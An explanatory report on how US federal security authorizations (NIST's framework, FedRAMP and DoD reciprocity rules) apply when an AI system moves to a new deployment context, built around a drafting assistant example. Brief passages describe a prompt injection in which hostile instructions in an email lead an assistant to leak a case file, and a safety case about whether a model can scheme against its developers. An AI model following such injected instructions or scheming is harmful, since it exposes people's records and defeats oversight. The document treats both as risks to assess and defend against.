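# Does an AI system's security and safety authorization transfer to new deployment contexts?

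## What an authorization covers and what transfer would mean

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal decision to accept the risk of running a particular information system for a particular purpose. Suppose a US federal agency has issued one for a drafting assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. Staff paste in their notes, the assistant returns a draft letter, and an editor reads the draft before anyone sends it. The vendor now offers the same product, with the same model, to a second agency, which wants to connect it to its case files and email. The second agency wants to know how much of the first agency's approval it can use and how much testing it must repeat.

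Agencies often face this question. The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The true totals are higher because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. Agencies deemed 445 of the listed uses "high-impact", and 102 run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. Those 102 uses may differ in configuration and level of risk.

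### Who authorizes, and what they sign for

The procedure comes from *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018), a guide by the US standards agency NIST to how federal bodies should manage security and privacy risk. It has seven steps: prepare, categorize the system by how much damage a loss would cause, select controls (safeguards such as access limits and logging), implement them, assess whether they work, authorize, and monitor.

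Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has worked with agencies and outside assessors to check cloud services against a common baseline of security controls. Each agency's own officials then use the results when deciding whether to run the service.

The authorizing official makes the decision. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study of military software approvals from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that contractors may carry out the assessment but only a government official can accept the risk. Under NIST's framework, the official must judge whether the risk to the organization, individuals, other organizations and the nation is acceptable. The terms of an authorization usually include an expiry date and may limit who can use the system, when, or with which functions. The official can withdraw the authorization if the operator breaks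 these terms.

The official authorizes everything inside the authorization boundary, including the system's components, data flows and connections. NIST counts people and processes as part of the system, along with the technology. Organizations have some freedom in drawing the boundary, and NIST suggests grouping elements that serve the same mission, handle similar information or operate in similar environments. Drawing the boundary too widely makes risk needlessly complicated to manage, while drawing it too narrowly increases the number of systems to manage separately.

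In the example, the first agency drew its boundary around the assistant, its hosting, the staff accounts and the editor's review. The second agency's case files and mail server are outside that boundary because the first agency had no reason to consider them. Once the second agency connects them, either the boundary has to grow or new data flows have to cross it, and NIST expects organizations to weigh the risk of such flows. DoD (2025), the US Department of Defense's guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, requires a written security agreement for connections to systems outside the boundary. Carroll counts the way people use a system and its data to support a mission as part of what the official approves, so the same software on a different mission, with different people and processes, currently needs its own ATO.

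Officials decide mostly from documents. The plans, test results, scans and risk records they review make up the body of evidence. In NIST's framework, its core is the authorization package, which contains an executive summary, security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a "plan of action and milestones", the owner's plan for dealing with known weaknesses. The official can ask for more. If the system contains an AI model, DoD's guide adds the model's source, training background, scan results and cybersecurity test results. For cloud services, FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* replaces the provider's security plan with a record of the provider's security decisions, and the plan of action with a list of weaknesses the provider has accepted. The agency uses the record of decisions for its own risk assessment.

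### The model and the system around it

A model turns an input into an output. The system is everything that supplies the input and determines what happens to the output. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the deploying organization gives the model before any user request), the documents the model can search, the filters on its input and output, and the people who check the results. It often includes a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls the model repeatedly or lets it act through tools. DoD's guide follows this distinction by requiring an ATO for the infrastructure that hosts the model but not for the model itself. Staff must still assess the model and put the findings in the system's package.

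The distinction also helps identify the source of harm. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the scaffold, infrastructure, permissions and oversight through which it acts. The same model failure can be harmless in one system and serious in another. Suppose the model occasionally invents a plausible case number. In the drafting tool, an editor removes it. In a system that looks up cases by number and emails the result, the invented number may match a real person's case, and the system would then send that person's file to a stranger.

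A model's surroundings also change what it produces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompting, document retrieval, tool interfaces and how users work as influences, and concludes that nobody can assess safety properties independently of the surrounding system. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It found that giving a model search access affects its output, and that accuracy scores alone miss significant differences in performance.

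Tests of a bare model still seem to have some value, although the conclusion about safety properties, taken literally, would make them all worthless. A model that gives dangerous advice in the simplest test is a poor candidate for any system. A pass is harder to interpret. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses, and that the scores often fail to predict how a deployed system performs.

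Specialists can leave it unclear which system a safety argument covers. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model lacked the ability to scheme, roughly to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the published argument did not make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The stated environment was "internal deployment", without full details of which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight. An official who inherits a safety case with these gaps cannot tell whether it covers a new system.

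### Security and safety

Federal rules define security as protecting information and systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. Its aims are confidentiality (only authorized people see the information), integrity (nobody improperly alters it) and availability (people can get it when they need it). Safety concerns whether the system's behaviour harms people or the mission. A system can be unsafe even when all its users are legitimate and all its servers are running.

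If the assistant drafts a letter giving someone sixty days to appeal a decision when the law allows thirty, the editor may miss the error. A recipient who trusts the letter and files after the thirty days then loses the appeal, even though nobody broke into the system and no record leaked.

NIST's framework already acknowledges this kind of gap for privacy, noting that some privacy risks arise from fully authorized activity. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a record but does not prevent disclosure to people who hold the key, so agencies choose separate privacy controls for such risks. Similarly, a well-secured model can still give a harmful answer.

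FedRAMP's treatment of AI services shows that a security review can leave out safety. In August 2025 it began prioritizing certain conversational AI services for review. The criteria in FedRAMP (2025) cover single sign-on, role-based access control, separation of customer data, demand from agencies, availability through a government purchasing schedule and readiness for a quick assessment, but not accuracy or harmful output. These criteria only determine which services are reviewed first, so they are weak evidence about what the review covers, but other documents also suggest that it leaves out safety. Nextgov's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech* (2024) reported that FedRAMP started collecting model cards (published descriptions of AI models) that year to check that the AI was of the kind advertised, not to assess its performance. FedRAMP (2026) currently defines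 a reportable incident as one that affects, or probably affects, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. On a plain reading, this definition excludes the letter with the wrong deadline.

Agencies often handle safety outside the security authorization. DoD's guide sets no performance expectations for AI systems and refers readers to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit. Under the guide, authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance metrics should inform their decisions. Evidence about the model's behaviour may therefore be in another office's files, and a second agency that asks only for the security package may never see it.

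Security and safety overlap, and they overlap more when a model can act. For example, someone could send the second agency an email containing a prompt injection, which is hostile instructions placed in content that a model reads. If the assistant follows those instructions and sends out a case file, its behaviour is the immediate cause of a breach of confidentiality.

### The parts of a deployment context

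The harm a failure does depends heavily on where it happens. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water. The spill matters less in a laboratory than in the house of a person who needs assistance.

An AI model's deployment context consists of the surroundings that make this difference when the model is in use. The table covers the parts of the drafting assistant's context one at a time, with the same model in every row.

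| Part of the context | At the first agency | At the second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Routine letters | Replies to people about their own cases |
| Users | Writers and editors | Caseworkers with a queue to clear |
| Data | Notes that staff paste in | Case files with medical and financial details |
| Instructions | "Use only the text supplied" | "Find the relevant file and propose a reply" |
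| Tools | None | File search and email |
| Permissions | None beyond returning a draft | Read any open case; send from the agency's address |
| Human oversight | An editor reads every draft | A supervisor samples some replies |
| Likely attackers | A dishonest employee, a password thief | Also anyone who can email the agency |

A tool is a function the model can call, and a permission limits what that function can reach. Adding file search is a small change if it can open only the case on the caseworker's screen, but a much larger one if it can open every case in the building.

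The example changes every part of the deployment at once, but in practice a single part may change, sometimes without anyone recording it. For example, an editor who has seen months of good drafts may start to skim them. This weakens the human oversight on which the authorization was based, but a vulnerability scan would not detect it because no software has changed.

### Permission, evidence and conclusion

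Asking whether an authorization transfers can mean asking about the permission to operate, the evidence behind it, or the conclusion the first official drew from that evidence, and the answer differs for each.

Permission does not transfer automatically. Under NIST's framework, an agency that relies on another's package issues its own decision, an "authorization to use", and the official who signs it carries the same responsibility for risk as one who signs an ATO. The rules on reciprocity, in which one organization accepts another's assessment evidence instead of repeating the work, determine how much assessment that official may skip. FedRAMP has renamed its "authorization" a "certification" because too many people, inside and outside government, took the old term to mean a blanket acceptance of risk across the federal government. Carroll describes much the same misconception among program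 managers and commercial contractors.

One agency can easily send its evidence to another. Suppose assessors tried a specific list of attacks on a specific configuration in March, and none worked. Their report will still be true when the second agency receives it, but it may not be relevant to that agency's deployment.

A conclusion rests on evidence and on conditions that often go unwritten. Suppose testers at the first agency spent a week trying to get personal data out of the assistant, failed, and concluded that it does not disclose personal data. That inference holds if the assistant had no personal data to draw on. At the second agency the assistant has access to case files, so the test report is still accurate but no longer supports the conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but nobody has checked whether the assistant discloses personal data from those files.

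Other conclusions still hold in the new deployment. If assessors found that the vendor encrypts stored data, connecting the assistant to email does not invalidate that finding, provided the second agency uses the same hosting.

An official can also permit a system to operate without having concluded much about its safety. NIST lets an official authorize a system for a short period, before all its controls are in place, so that staff can test it in live conditions with few users and extra logging. Another agency would be wrong to read such an authorization as a finding that the system is safe.

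Under DoD's guide, reciprocity for AI systems depends on a review of whether the existing documentation meets the requirements and security objectives of the new use. The second agency has to review each claim in the documentation separately, not just the file as a whole, and identify which conditions at the first agency the claim depends on.

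## What a second organization may accept without repeating the assessment

If the drafting assistant is a cloud service with a FedRAMP certification, federal law requires the second agency to presume that the existing assessment of the provider's security is adequate, which removes a large share of the work. The agency still has to decide whether the product is acceptable when connected to its case files and mail server.

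### The steps of reuse

FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* instructs agency staff to define their needs before turning to the provider's paperwork. Staff first describe the work, the users, the information, the connections to other systems and any prohibited uses. They draw the boundary of their own system and rate it low, moderate or high according to the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. Before anyone reads the vendor's evidence, the second agency would therefore record that caseworkers will open files with medical details and that the assistant will send email. An agency that reads the package first could easily describe its needs in terms of what the product already does.

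Staff also confirm that FedRAMP applies. According to FedRAMP, this depends on how the agency uses the service, and many uses are exempt, especially applications that other agencies could not reuse.

Next they obtain the package. Under the older instructions in FedRAMP's *Reusing Authorizations for Cloud Products Quick Guide*, staff signed an access form and a non-disclosure agreement and sent the form to FedRAMP. Some vendors now hold the material themselves. OpenAI (2026), for example, keeps its evidence in an online portal and asks agencies to email for access to the package.

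A package covers a particular version of a service, so reviewers check that the agency will use that version. They look at which features and third-party resources are inside the certification boundary, what known risks remain, and what the customer must configure. They also check that the provider still supplies the monitoring data that keeps the certification current.

The agency can then accept the evidence for the provider's own work. FedRAMP tells agencies to reuse this material as far as possible without copying it into their own security plans, which should describe only what the agency configures, operates or inherits. An agency inherits a control when it relies on a safeguard that someone else runs. Carroll reports that an application designed for one of the military's pre-secured computing platforms can inherit more than 80 percent of its required controls. That percentage doesn't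 reflect how important each control is. The controls left to the second agency would include the limit on which case files the assistant can open.

The agency has to assess the rest itself. FedRAMP instructs agencies to test that staff accounts connect properly, that required logs reach the agency's security monitoring, that settings stay in place, and that staff can carry out incident and recovery procedures. Agency policy may also allow a short pilot with public or negligible-impact information, if staff define the users, duration and exit criteria beforehand.

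For the assistant, the division of work might look like this:

| Claim | What the second agency does |
|---|---|
| The vendor encrypts stored data | Accepts the package's evidence |
| Only agency staff can sign in | Accepts that the product supports this; tests its own connection |
| Security staff can see which files the assistant opened | Accepts the product's logging; tests that its own file search creates a record and that the record arrives |
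| The assistant opens only the cases a caseworker may see | Tests it, because the agency built the connection |
| Replies give the correct appeal deadline | Tests it, because a security package does not cover accuracy |

Finally, the agency authorizes its own information system, which uses the cloud service. FedRAMP insists that the agency should never issue a standalone ATO for the service itself. The authorization document should identify the approved use, the information, the boundary, the required configurations and any restrictions, so that a third agency that later wants to reuse the work can see what the official approved.

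### The presumption of adequacy

Congress enacted section 3613 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, in December 2022. Under this section, the assessment of security controls and the materials in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate" cloud products and services. Agencies must still comply with federal information security law, and an agency head may still find a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the package.

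The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set conditions on the presumption in its 2024 memorandum M-24-15. The presumption applies to systems at or below the impact level that FedRAMP assessed, and only while the provider keeps up continuous monitoring. An agency can overcome it by demonstrating a need, such as for extra controls that a law requires for its particular use. The agency can also find the package "wholly or substantially deficient" for an authorization, but must then document why and tell FedRAMP.

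Under FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules (2026), which took effect on July 4, agencies must not demand more information or materials from a certified provider than FedRAMP requires. An agency can make an exception only if its head or a delegate determines that there is a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. A security reviewer can therefore no longer routinely send the provider the agency's own long questionnaire, though agencies may still ask for clarification.

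The second agency might reasonably want the vendor's records of how often prompt injections in email succeed against the model. If FedRAMP does not require those records, the agency seems to need a formal determination under this restriction before it can insist on them. Its plan to connect the assistant to incoming mail looks like a good basis for claiming a demonstrable need. The rule also does not prevent the agency from testing prompt injections on its own deployment.

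FedRAMP's new labels also do not fully match OMB's memorandum, which ties the presumption to low, moderate and high impact levels. FedRAMP now grants certifications in Classes A to D. It regards Class A as adequate for pilots and uses with negligible risk, Class B for most low-impact systems, Class C for most low- or moderate-impact systems, and Class D for most systems at any level. With compensating controls, some systems can go above the usual range for their class. The classes measure how much assurance information a provider has committed to supply, and FedRAMP warns agencies not to treat them as measures of security or replacements for impact levels. A Class C certificate therefore does not settle whether the second agency may put its medical records into the service.

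OMB's memorandum requires an agency's own official to sign an authorization even when the agency reuses every document in the package. The 2026 rules also require agencies to complete the ATO process for any system that uses a certified service. FedRAMP's director decides only what risk is acceptable for a service to carry the FedRAMP label, which OMB says is not an endorsement of the product.

Under the sunset clause that FedRAMP reproduces with the act, the statutory presumption expires on December 23, 2027, five years after enactment, unless Congress renews it. Carroll notes that an ATO can run for up to three years, so one signed now could still be in force after the presumption it relied on has expired. The clause doesn't affect OMB's wider authority over federal information security, so OMB could probably keep asking agencies to reuse packages.

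### What certified AI services have been assessed for

OpenAI announced on April 27, 2026 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform had received "20x Moderate" authorization under FedRAMP 20x, a faster certification route that relies more on automated evidence. The route began as a pilot, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced its wider opening in June. Around the start of November, the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a Class C certification under the full 2026 rules, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). OpenAI's certification is also Class C but dates from the pilot. Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B pilot certification, and Anthropic has a product in the process.

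Assessments under 20x use "Key Security Indicators", which measure security outcomes and replace providers' written descriptions of their safeguards. OpenAI's package describes the assessment scope, the split of responsibilities between provider and customer, the supported features and the supporting evidence. An agency can learn much from it about how OpenAI runs the service, but OpenAI says the missions that may use its products are "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions".

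A second agency may have no earlier agency's judgment to rely on. FedRAMP lists ChatGPT's certification under the "Program" path, which OMB created partly for services without a sponsoring agency. On that path, FedRAMP's director signs the certification after FedRAMP has assessed the provider's security. No agency needs to have found any particular use of ChatGPT acceptable.

OpenAI suggests that agencies use the API to build case management tools and services for citizens, which is close to what the second agency plans. The certification covers the API, but the agency or its contractor would write the tool, choose its instructions and connect it to the files. The provider's package contains no test of that tool because it did not exist during the assessment.

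Scope can also be narrower than a product's name suggests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that the web version for government supports only the basic chat mode, and that API requests must go to a separate government address. Specialized models for images, speech, transcription and life science are not yet available. The scope changes over time, too. What appears to be an earlier version of the page listed only one way to use the service on a desktop, through a specific release of a command-line coding tool. The newer version lists a desktop product with automations, plug-ins and a "Work" mode. An official who approved the service from the earlier list would not have considered these features, and needs to know whether staff can now switch them on.

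Two Class C services can also differ in ways that matter for safety. Perplexity advertises live web search within its certified environment. ChatGPT's government version searches stored copies of web pages, so its results may be out of date, and OpenAI advises staff to check the source when current information is essential. This difference would matter to an agency drafting letters about a benefit whose rules changed last week.

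It is hard to tell how often agencies reuse these certifications. FedRAMP's listing for ChatGPT showed one authorization, and its older listing for *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* showed one authorization and no reuses when the product was still Class B. Will reports that the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture can now use Perplexity under its new certification. FedRAMP told agencies and vendors that products from the 20x pilot were already in wide use across government, but that it lacked the data to show this in its marketplace. The low counts are therefore poor evidence that agencies are repeating the assessment.

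### Reciprocity in the Defense Department

The Department of Defense (DoD) has had a similar policy for years. Its Instruction 8510.01, which governs risk management, presumes that officials will accept existing test results and authorization documents. In practice they often did not, and DoD complained in a memo that its components "frequently do not evaluate the body of evidence" behind one another's authorizations. It ordered them to reuse as much of that evidence as they could.

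The department tried again in 2024 with its Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook. In a memo that year, DoD's deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, wrote that she expected officials to reuse tests "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great". The receiving official can still refuse, but a program office can appeal. When two authorizing officials cannot agree, their components' chief information officers try to settle the dispute, and if they fail, it goes to the department's chief information officer.

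Congress has since directed the department, in section 1522 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, to write a policy requiring officials to accept security analysis that another military component has already authorized, and to standardize the documents. Carroll regards the fiscal 2026 act as the most direct intervention so far. It sets mandatory timelines, provides appeals for delayed authorizations, and requires written justifications for delay and reports to Congress on approvals and denials.

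In September 2025 the department also announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which includes reciprocity among its ten principles and moves from periodic checklists toward continuous monitoring. Its 2026 AI strategy calls for rapid reciprocity, and Secretary Pete Hegseth said that year that the department now treated barriers such as ATOs as operational risks. Carroll, writing in August 2026, considered the construct too new to judge. Under all of these measures the receiving official still makes the decision, and none of them binds the intelligence agencies. A military system that handles those agencies' most sensitive material needs a separate authorization from an official with intelligence authority.

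DoD accepts part of FedRAMP's work. It sorts cloud services by its own impact levels, which differ from the low, moderate and high ratings civilian agencies use. Level 2 covers public and other less sensitive information, and under its cloud requirements DoD accepts a FedRAMP Moderate authorization at this level without assessing the same controls again. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. At this level, DoD adds its own controls to the FedRAMP baseline, sets rules for connecting the service to military networks, and conducts its own review. This mapping is based on the old Moderate label, so an official with a Class C package should confirm what DoD will accept.

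Officials can also disagree about which level a system needs. Levels 4 and 5 both cover controlled unclassified information, but Level 5 applies to "national security systems", a term that Carroll found organizations interpret differently. If the first official chose Level 4 and the second requires Level 5, the original evidence is not enough, even though the software and data are the same.

### Should acceptance be automatic?

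Carroll argues that reciprocity within the military has largely failed. Officials require different controls and different documents, even for similar missions. Program offices often cannot find out that a reusable package exists, and when they can, the original official has to approve access by hand. Staff must then search the package for what applies to them, which is especially hard when a cloud provider and its customer share responsibility for a control. Many offices give up, start a new package and upload the old documents again.

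The official who receives a package also has little reason to accept it. Officials take the blame if they accept another office's work and a breach follows, but nobody holds them accountable for delays. Some are responsible for hundreds of systems and have a handful of staff, so they may send back a package in an unfamiliar format.

The delays can do serious harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software problems whose fixes were waiting for authorization. Less visibly, engineers spend hours reformatting evidence when they could be looking for weaknesses.

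Carroll proposes automatic reciprocity for defined classes of system that meet published critical controls. A valid ATO from any military or intelligence official would give immediate permission to field the system across a service. Continuous attack testing by AI systems would back up this automatic acceptance, and a "no list" would exclude high-risk missions such as nuclear command and control, next-generation fighter aircraft and nuclear submarines. Carroll rejects an earlier Defense Innovation Board proposal to skip all compliance work before authorization, because a financial penalty cannot undo the loss of sensitive data.

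The case for accepting an existing assessment is strong for safeguards that stay the same wherever the software runs. A second official who re-examines the same vendor's encryption on the same servers is unlikely to learn much. Some refusals of a package have a poor reason, such as an unfamiliar template, but others may have a good one, such as a different mission or a lower tolerance for risk. Carroll accepts that a technology can be insecure in one setting and acceptable in another. A rule that made acceptance automatic would override both kinds of refusal, and nobody seems to have counted how often each occurs.

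The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on how long ATOs take and found none for the whole process or any of its stages. Program managers count from the contract award, while authorizing officials count from when they receive a complete package. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months, and more than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to online portals. Publishing the requirements and opening the portals might remove much of that delay without requiring anyone to accept a package they have not reviewed. The new reports to Congress may eventually supply better figures. Congress already requires annual reports on the average time to issue FedRAMP authorizations, but those do not measure how long each agency then takes to issue its own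 ATO.

Carroll's own evidence also points to a risk in the proposal. Because officials are scarce and their standards differ, some programs go "authorizing official shopping" and benefit from finding one who asks for less. They would have more reason to seek out the most lenient official if a single approval let them use a system across a whole service. Assessments currently range from a phone call to a physical audit, and many assessors know little about AI. Published critical controls would set a minimum standard if every official applied them with similar care. Continuous attack testing could expose weaknesses that a lenient official had missed, but it would be less likely to reveal that an assistant gives honest users the wrong deadline.

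The list of exclusions would rule out the most dangerous missions but not an ordinary office system that has gained new capabilities. Whether such a system needed its own approval would depend largely on how the department defined its classes. A class such as "text assistants on approved cloud hosting" would include both versions of the drafting assistant, so approval of the first would also cover the second, with its access to case files and email. If the definition also limited data and permissions, for instance by excluding personal records and outgoing mail, only the first version would qualify.

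## How the model is handled inside an authorized system

Existing rules let an approved system receive a new model, and sometimes a new capability, without a new authorization. Within DoD, this depends mainly on whether the change alters the system's risk. Commercial cloud providers categorize their own changes, and the category determines whether agencies hear about a change beforehand, afterwards or not at all.

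### The model as a component

DoD issued its Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide in 2024 and revised it in July 2025. The guide is advice on how to apply binding policy, and each military component may meet that policy in its own way. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, although DoD recommends using it during upgrades and annual reviews. An official who receives another component's package therefore cannot assume that the component followed the guide.

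DoD requires an ATO only for the hosting infrastructure, which supplies computing power, storage, network connections and security monitoring. The model runs inside that infrastructure's authorization boundary, and DoD classes the model as technology "below the system level". Such components go through a process called Assess Only, in which staff assess the component's security but no official authorizes it separately.

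Staff take the infrastructure through the ordinary risk management steps, starting from the mission owner's needs. Meanwhile, the model's developers and a cybersecurity team identify the model's security requirements, select controls and assess the model against them. They check that nobody has altered the model's files, review the code and look for risks in the supply chain. They compile a software bill of materials, which lists the software components the model depends on. The team adds all this to the infrastructure's authorization package, along with a recommended impact category. A security assessor reviews the combined package, and the authorizing official then decides on the system as a whole.

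If scans find serious weaknesses in the hosting, administrators fix them and the team retests the model, because a security fix can impair it. If a weakness remains, the official can refuse the authorization or accept the risk in writing, with a plan to address it.

DoD wants organizations to keep models in a secure catalogue where other missions can find and adapt them. Some evidence is easy to reuse. For example, a check that nobody has altered the model's files holds for any system that runs the same files. If another mission fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new examples), the files change and staff have to repeat the check.

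The guide's appendix lists security controls to consider at each stage of a system's life, with separate columns for infrastructure and models. The list for development includes penetration testing, in which testers attack a system as an intruder would, and analysis of how a change affects security, but the list for deployed systems includes neither. DoD presents the lists as a starting point and elsewhere calls for testing in a realistic operational environment. Still, a team that relied only on the lists could test a model's defenses in a development environment without live email and never repeat the test after connecting the model to real email.

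### Adding a model to an approved system

According to DoD, an authorized system typically needs no new authorization when staff add a model to it. The cybersecurity team must first confirm that the model does not introduce unacceptable risk, and should scan for vulnerabilities and insecure code. If the system's "risk posture" changes, it should get a new authorization. The authorizing official makes the final decision on whether one is necessary.

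This default saves a lot of work when the hosting stays the same. An organization that replaces its model several times a year would learn little from reassessing the same servers and user accounts each time. The judgment about risk posture is the weak point, because DoD sets no threshold for how large a change must be. Two models can pass the same scans and behave very differently, so a team that looks only at scan results might miss an important change.

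Evidence about performance therefore matters even though authorizing officials are not responsible for performance. The guide requires the model's team to test whether performance is within accepted limits, and recommends including the results in the authorization package. If the team includes them, a second official has some evidence about behaviour as well as security. The limits have to come from elsewhere, such as each component's own work on particular uses.

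Suppose tests of a new model find one wrong appeal deadline in every 200 drafts. In the drafting assistant, an editor checks each deadline against the law before the letter goes out, so the official might reasonably accept the model without a new authorization. In a system that emails replies without review, about five in every thousand letters would go out with a wrong deadline. The official has to decide whether the organization can accept the resulting harm, but not whether one error in 200 is good performance. Someone else, probably the mission owner, has to be responsible for the error rate.

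DoD also advises teams to check, at least at every reauthorization, whether the information a system produces means the system needs a higher impact category. Teams should consider aggregation too, because a collection of facts can be more sensitive than any one of them. A model that summarizes a hundred case files on one page could raise this problem even if staff had approved access to every file.

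### What reciprocity requires for an AI system

Section 4.2 of DoD's guide covers reciprocity. The receiving organization reviews the model's test results, the assessment and authorization documents, how the first organization acquired the system, and the development process and team. It then judges whether these meet the requirements and security objectives of the new use case.

Reviewers judge the old evidence against the requirements of the new use. A complete and careful package of evidence can still fail the review if it addresses different requirements.

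If both agencies in the drafting example were military components, the second would start by rating its own needs for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its case files contain medical details, so its confidentiality objective would probably be higher than the first agency's. The evidence on encryption might meet that objective, but the second agency would need a new disclosure test because the first agency's assistant had no personal data to reveal.

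The comparison is only as complete as the second component's list of requirements. If that list includes security objectives but not accuracy, the component's reviewers could follow section 4.2 faithfully and never check whether replies give the right deadline.

### How FedRAMP sorts changes to a cloud service

FedRAMP's rules cover changes that a provider makes to its own certified product. Providers previously had to request permission for significant changes. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), that requirement was one of the largest incentives for building separate government versions of commercial services. Since February 2026, providers have been able to notify agencies instead of requesting permission.

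The current rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). Providers have been able to adopt them since July 4, 2026. From January 1, 2027, providers need to follow them to maintain a certification, subject to grace periods. For services certified under the older "Rev5" route, the grace period ends on June 1, 2027. In December 2026, a provider may be following either the old process or the new one, so an agency should ask which.

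A change counts as significant if it is "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", a definition that FedRAMP takes from NIST. The provider then works through the following questions in order and stops at the first "yes".

| Question | Category | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the change likely to alter the certification class of the whole service? | Class change | Obtain a new assessment |
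| Does this kind of change recur regularly in operations or in fixing vulnerabilities? | Routine recurring | Nothing; formal notice is unnecessary |
| Does it introduce substantive potential security risks that need assessment in depth? | Transformative | Notify agencies at least 30 business days before starting, again at least 10 business days before, and after the change |
| Does it fit none of the categories above? | Adaptive | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |

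Routine changes include ordinary patches and adding server capacity. For a transformative change, the first notice describes the initial plans and likely effects on security, and the second gives the final plans. The provider must notify agencies again within five business days after finishing the change, and once more within five business days after verifying it. The last notice includes any new risks and any security assessment report.

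An agency can use the thirty business days, about six weeks, to test the change, restrict a feature or consider whether to keep using the service, but it cannot veto the change under the rules. FedRAMP can require a provider that is under a formal corrective action plan to get approval before making changes. In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change first and supply the notices and assessment later.

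FedRAMP gives two AI examples, neither of which was in its May 2025 draft guidance. Adding models to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it does not expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects federal customer data in a new way, such as by integrating a new third-party service or training on the data, is a transformative change.

Both examples depend on what happens to the data. This suits a security program, but a change can therefore have a large effect on safety and still count as adaptive. A new model that gives worse legal information but processes the same files on the same servers fits FedRAMP's adaptive example.

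The provider chooses the category of a change. It must explain its choice in the notice, describe the effects on customers and attach its analysis of the business or security impact. It must also keep auditable records of how it evaluated changes and show them to FedRAMP on request, but it need not include them in the certification package. An agency can therefore question the category of a change it hears about, but may never learn of one that the provider considered routine or insignificant.

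FedRAMP requires providers to notify agencies that already use the service and encourages them to notify prospective customers. Providers must also keep the past twelve months of notices with their certification data. The second agency should read those notices before relying on an older test report, since the service may have received a new model after the test.

### Three changes to classify

If the vendor of the drafting assistant replaces its model with a newer version, on the same hosting and without sending data anywhere new, this is probably an adaptive change. FedRAMP's example is about adding a model, but its reasoning about data applies equally well to replacing one. The vendor may notify agencies up to ten business days after finishing the change, so caseworkers could use the new model for two weeks before their agency hears about it.

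A vendor that updates its models every month would be safer classifying the updates as adaptive than calling them routine and sending no notice. FedRAMP treats normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle as routine, but its example of an adaptive change specifically covers new models. The classification would change if the newer version ran on another company's servers, because federal data would then reach a new service. An agency that needs advance notice of every model replacement should try to get this into its contract, since the rules alone do not guarantee it. How the agency responds to such an update belongs in its ongoing monitoring plan.

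Now suppose the vendor adds web search run by an outside company. If a caseworker asks whether a person is eligible for a benefit, the assistant might include case details in the query it sends that company. Federal customer data would then go to a new third party, which matches FedRAMP's example of a transformative change. The vendor would have to give notice twice, 30 and 10 business days before the change began.

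FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) also requires vendors to document outside services that are likely to handle federal customer data or affect the data's security. The vendor must record how it uses and configures the service, why it needs it, and what it does to reduce the potential impact on federal data. The second agency can use this record to decide whether to allow search. The agency also needs to know whether it can switch search off, and FedRAMP advises agencies to check before first use that they can restrict features they have not approved.

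Replacing one search company with a very similar one is harder to classify. FedRAMP gives like-for-like replacement as an example of an adaptive change, but it treats replacing a critical third-party service that handles a significant portion of information as transformative. The vendor would therefore need to work out how much federal information the search company receives. The case for calling the change adaptive would be stronger if the search ran entirely on stored pages within the vendor's certified service, because no new company would receive the queries.

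Finally, suppose the vendor changes nothing, but the second agency connects its own case database through a connector that the certified service already includes. FedRAMP's notification rules cover changes that providers make to their own products, so the vendor has nothing to classify and no notice to send. It may not know what the database contains.

The agency's own system has changed, however. The assistant can now retrieve medical and financial records, which is likely to affect the system's privacy posture and so fits NIST's definition of a significant change. The agency's authorizing official must decide whether the existing authorization covers the connection. FedRAMP lets agencies determine whether a service suits their information, mission and integrations. According to FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization*, agencies are also responsible for monitoring the systems they authorize,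 including any certified services within them.

Of the three changes, this one most affects the people whose records are in the database, and it is the only one that produces no notice from outside the agency. The agency has to catch it through its own change control, for example by requiring security staff to approve every new data connection. A third agency that later reads the vendor's notices would not find the change there and would have to ask the second agency for its authorization documents.

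If the vendor built a new connector for the agency, it would have to classify its own change. The change might be adaptive if the connector resembled existing ones, or transformative if it let the assistant use federal data in a new way. Either way, the agency would need to assess the connection to its own database.

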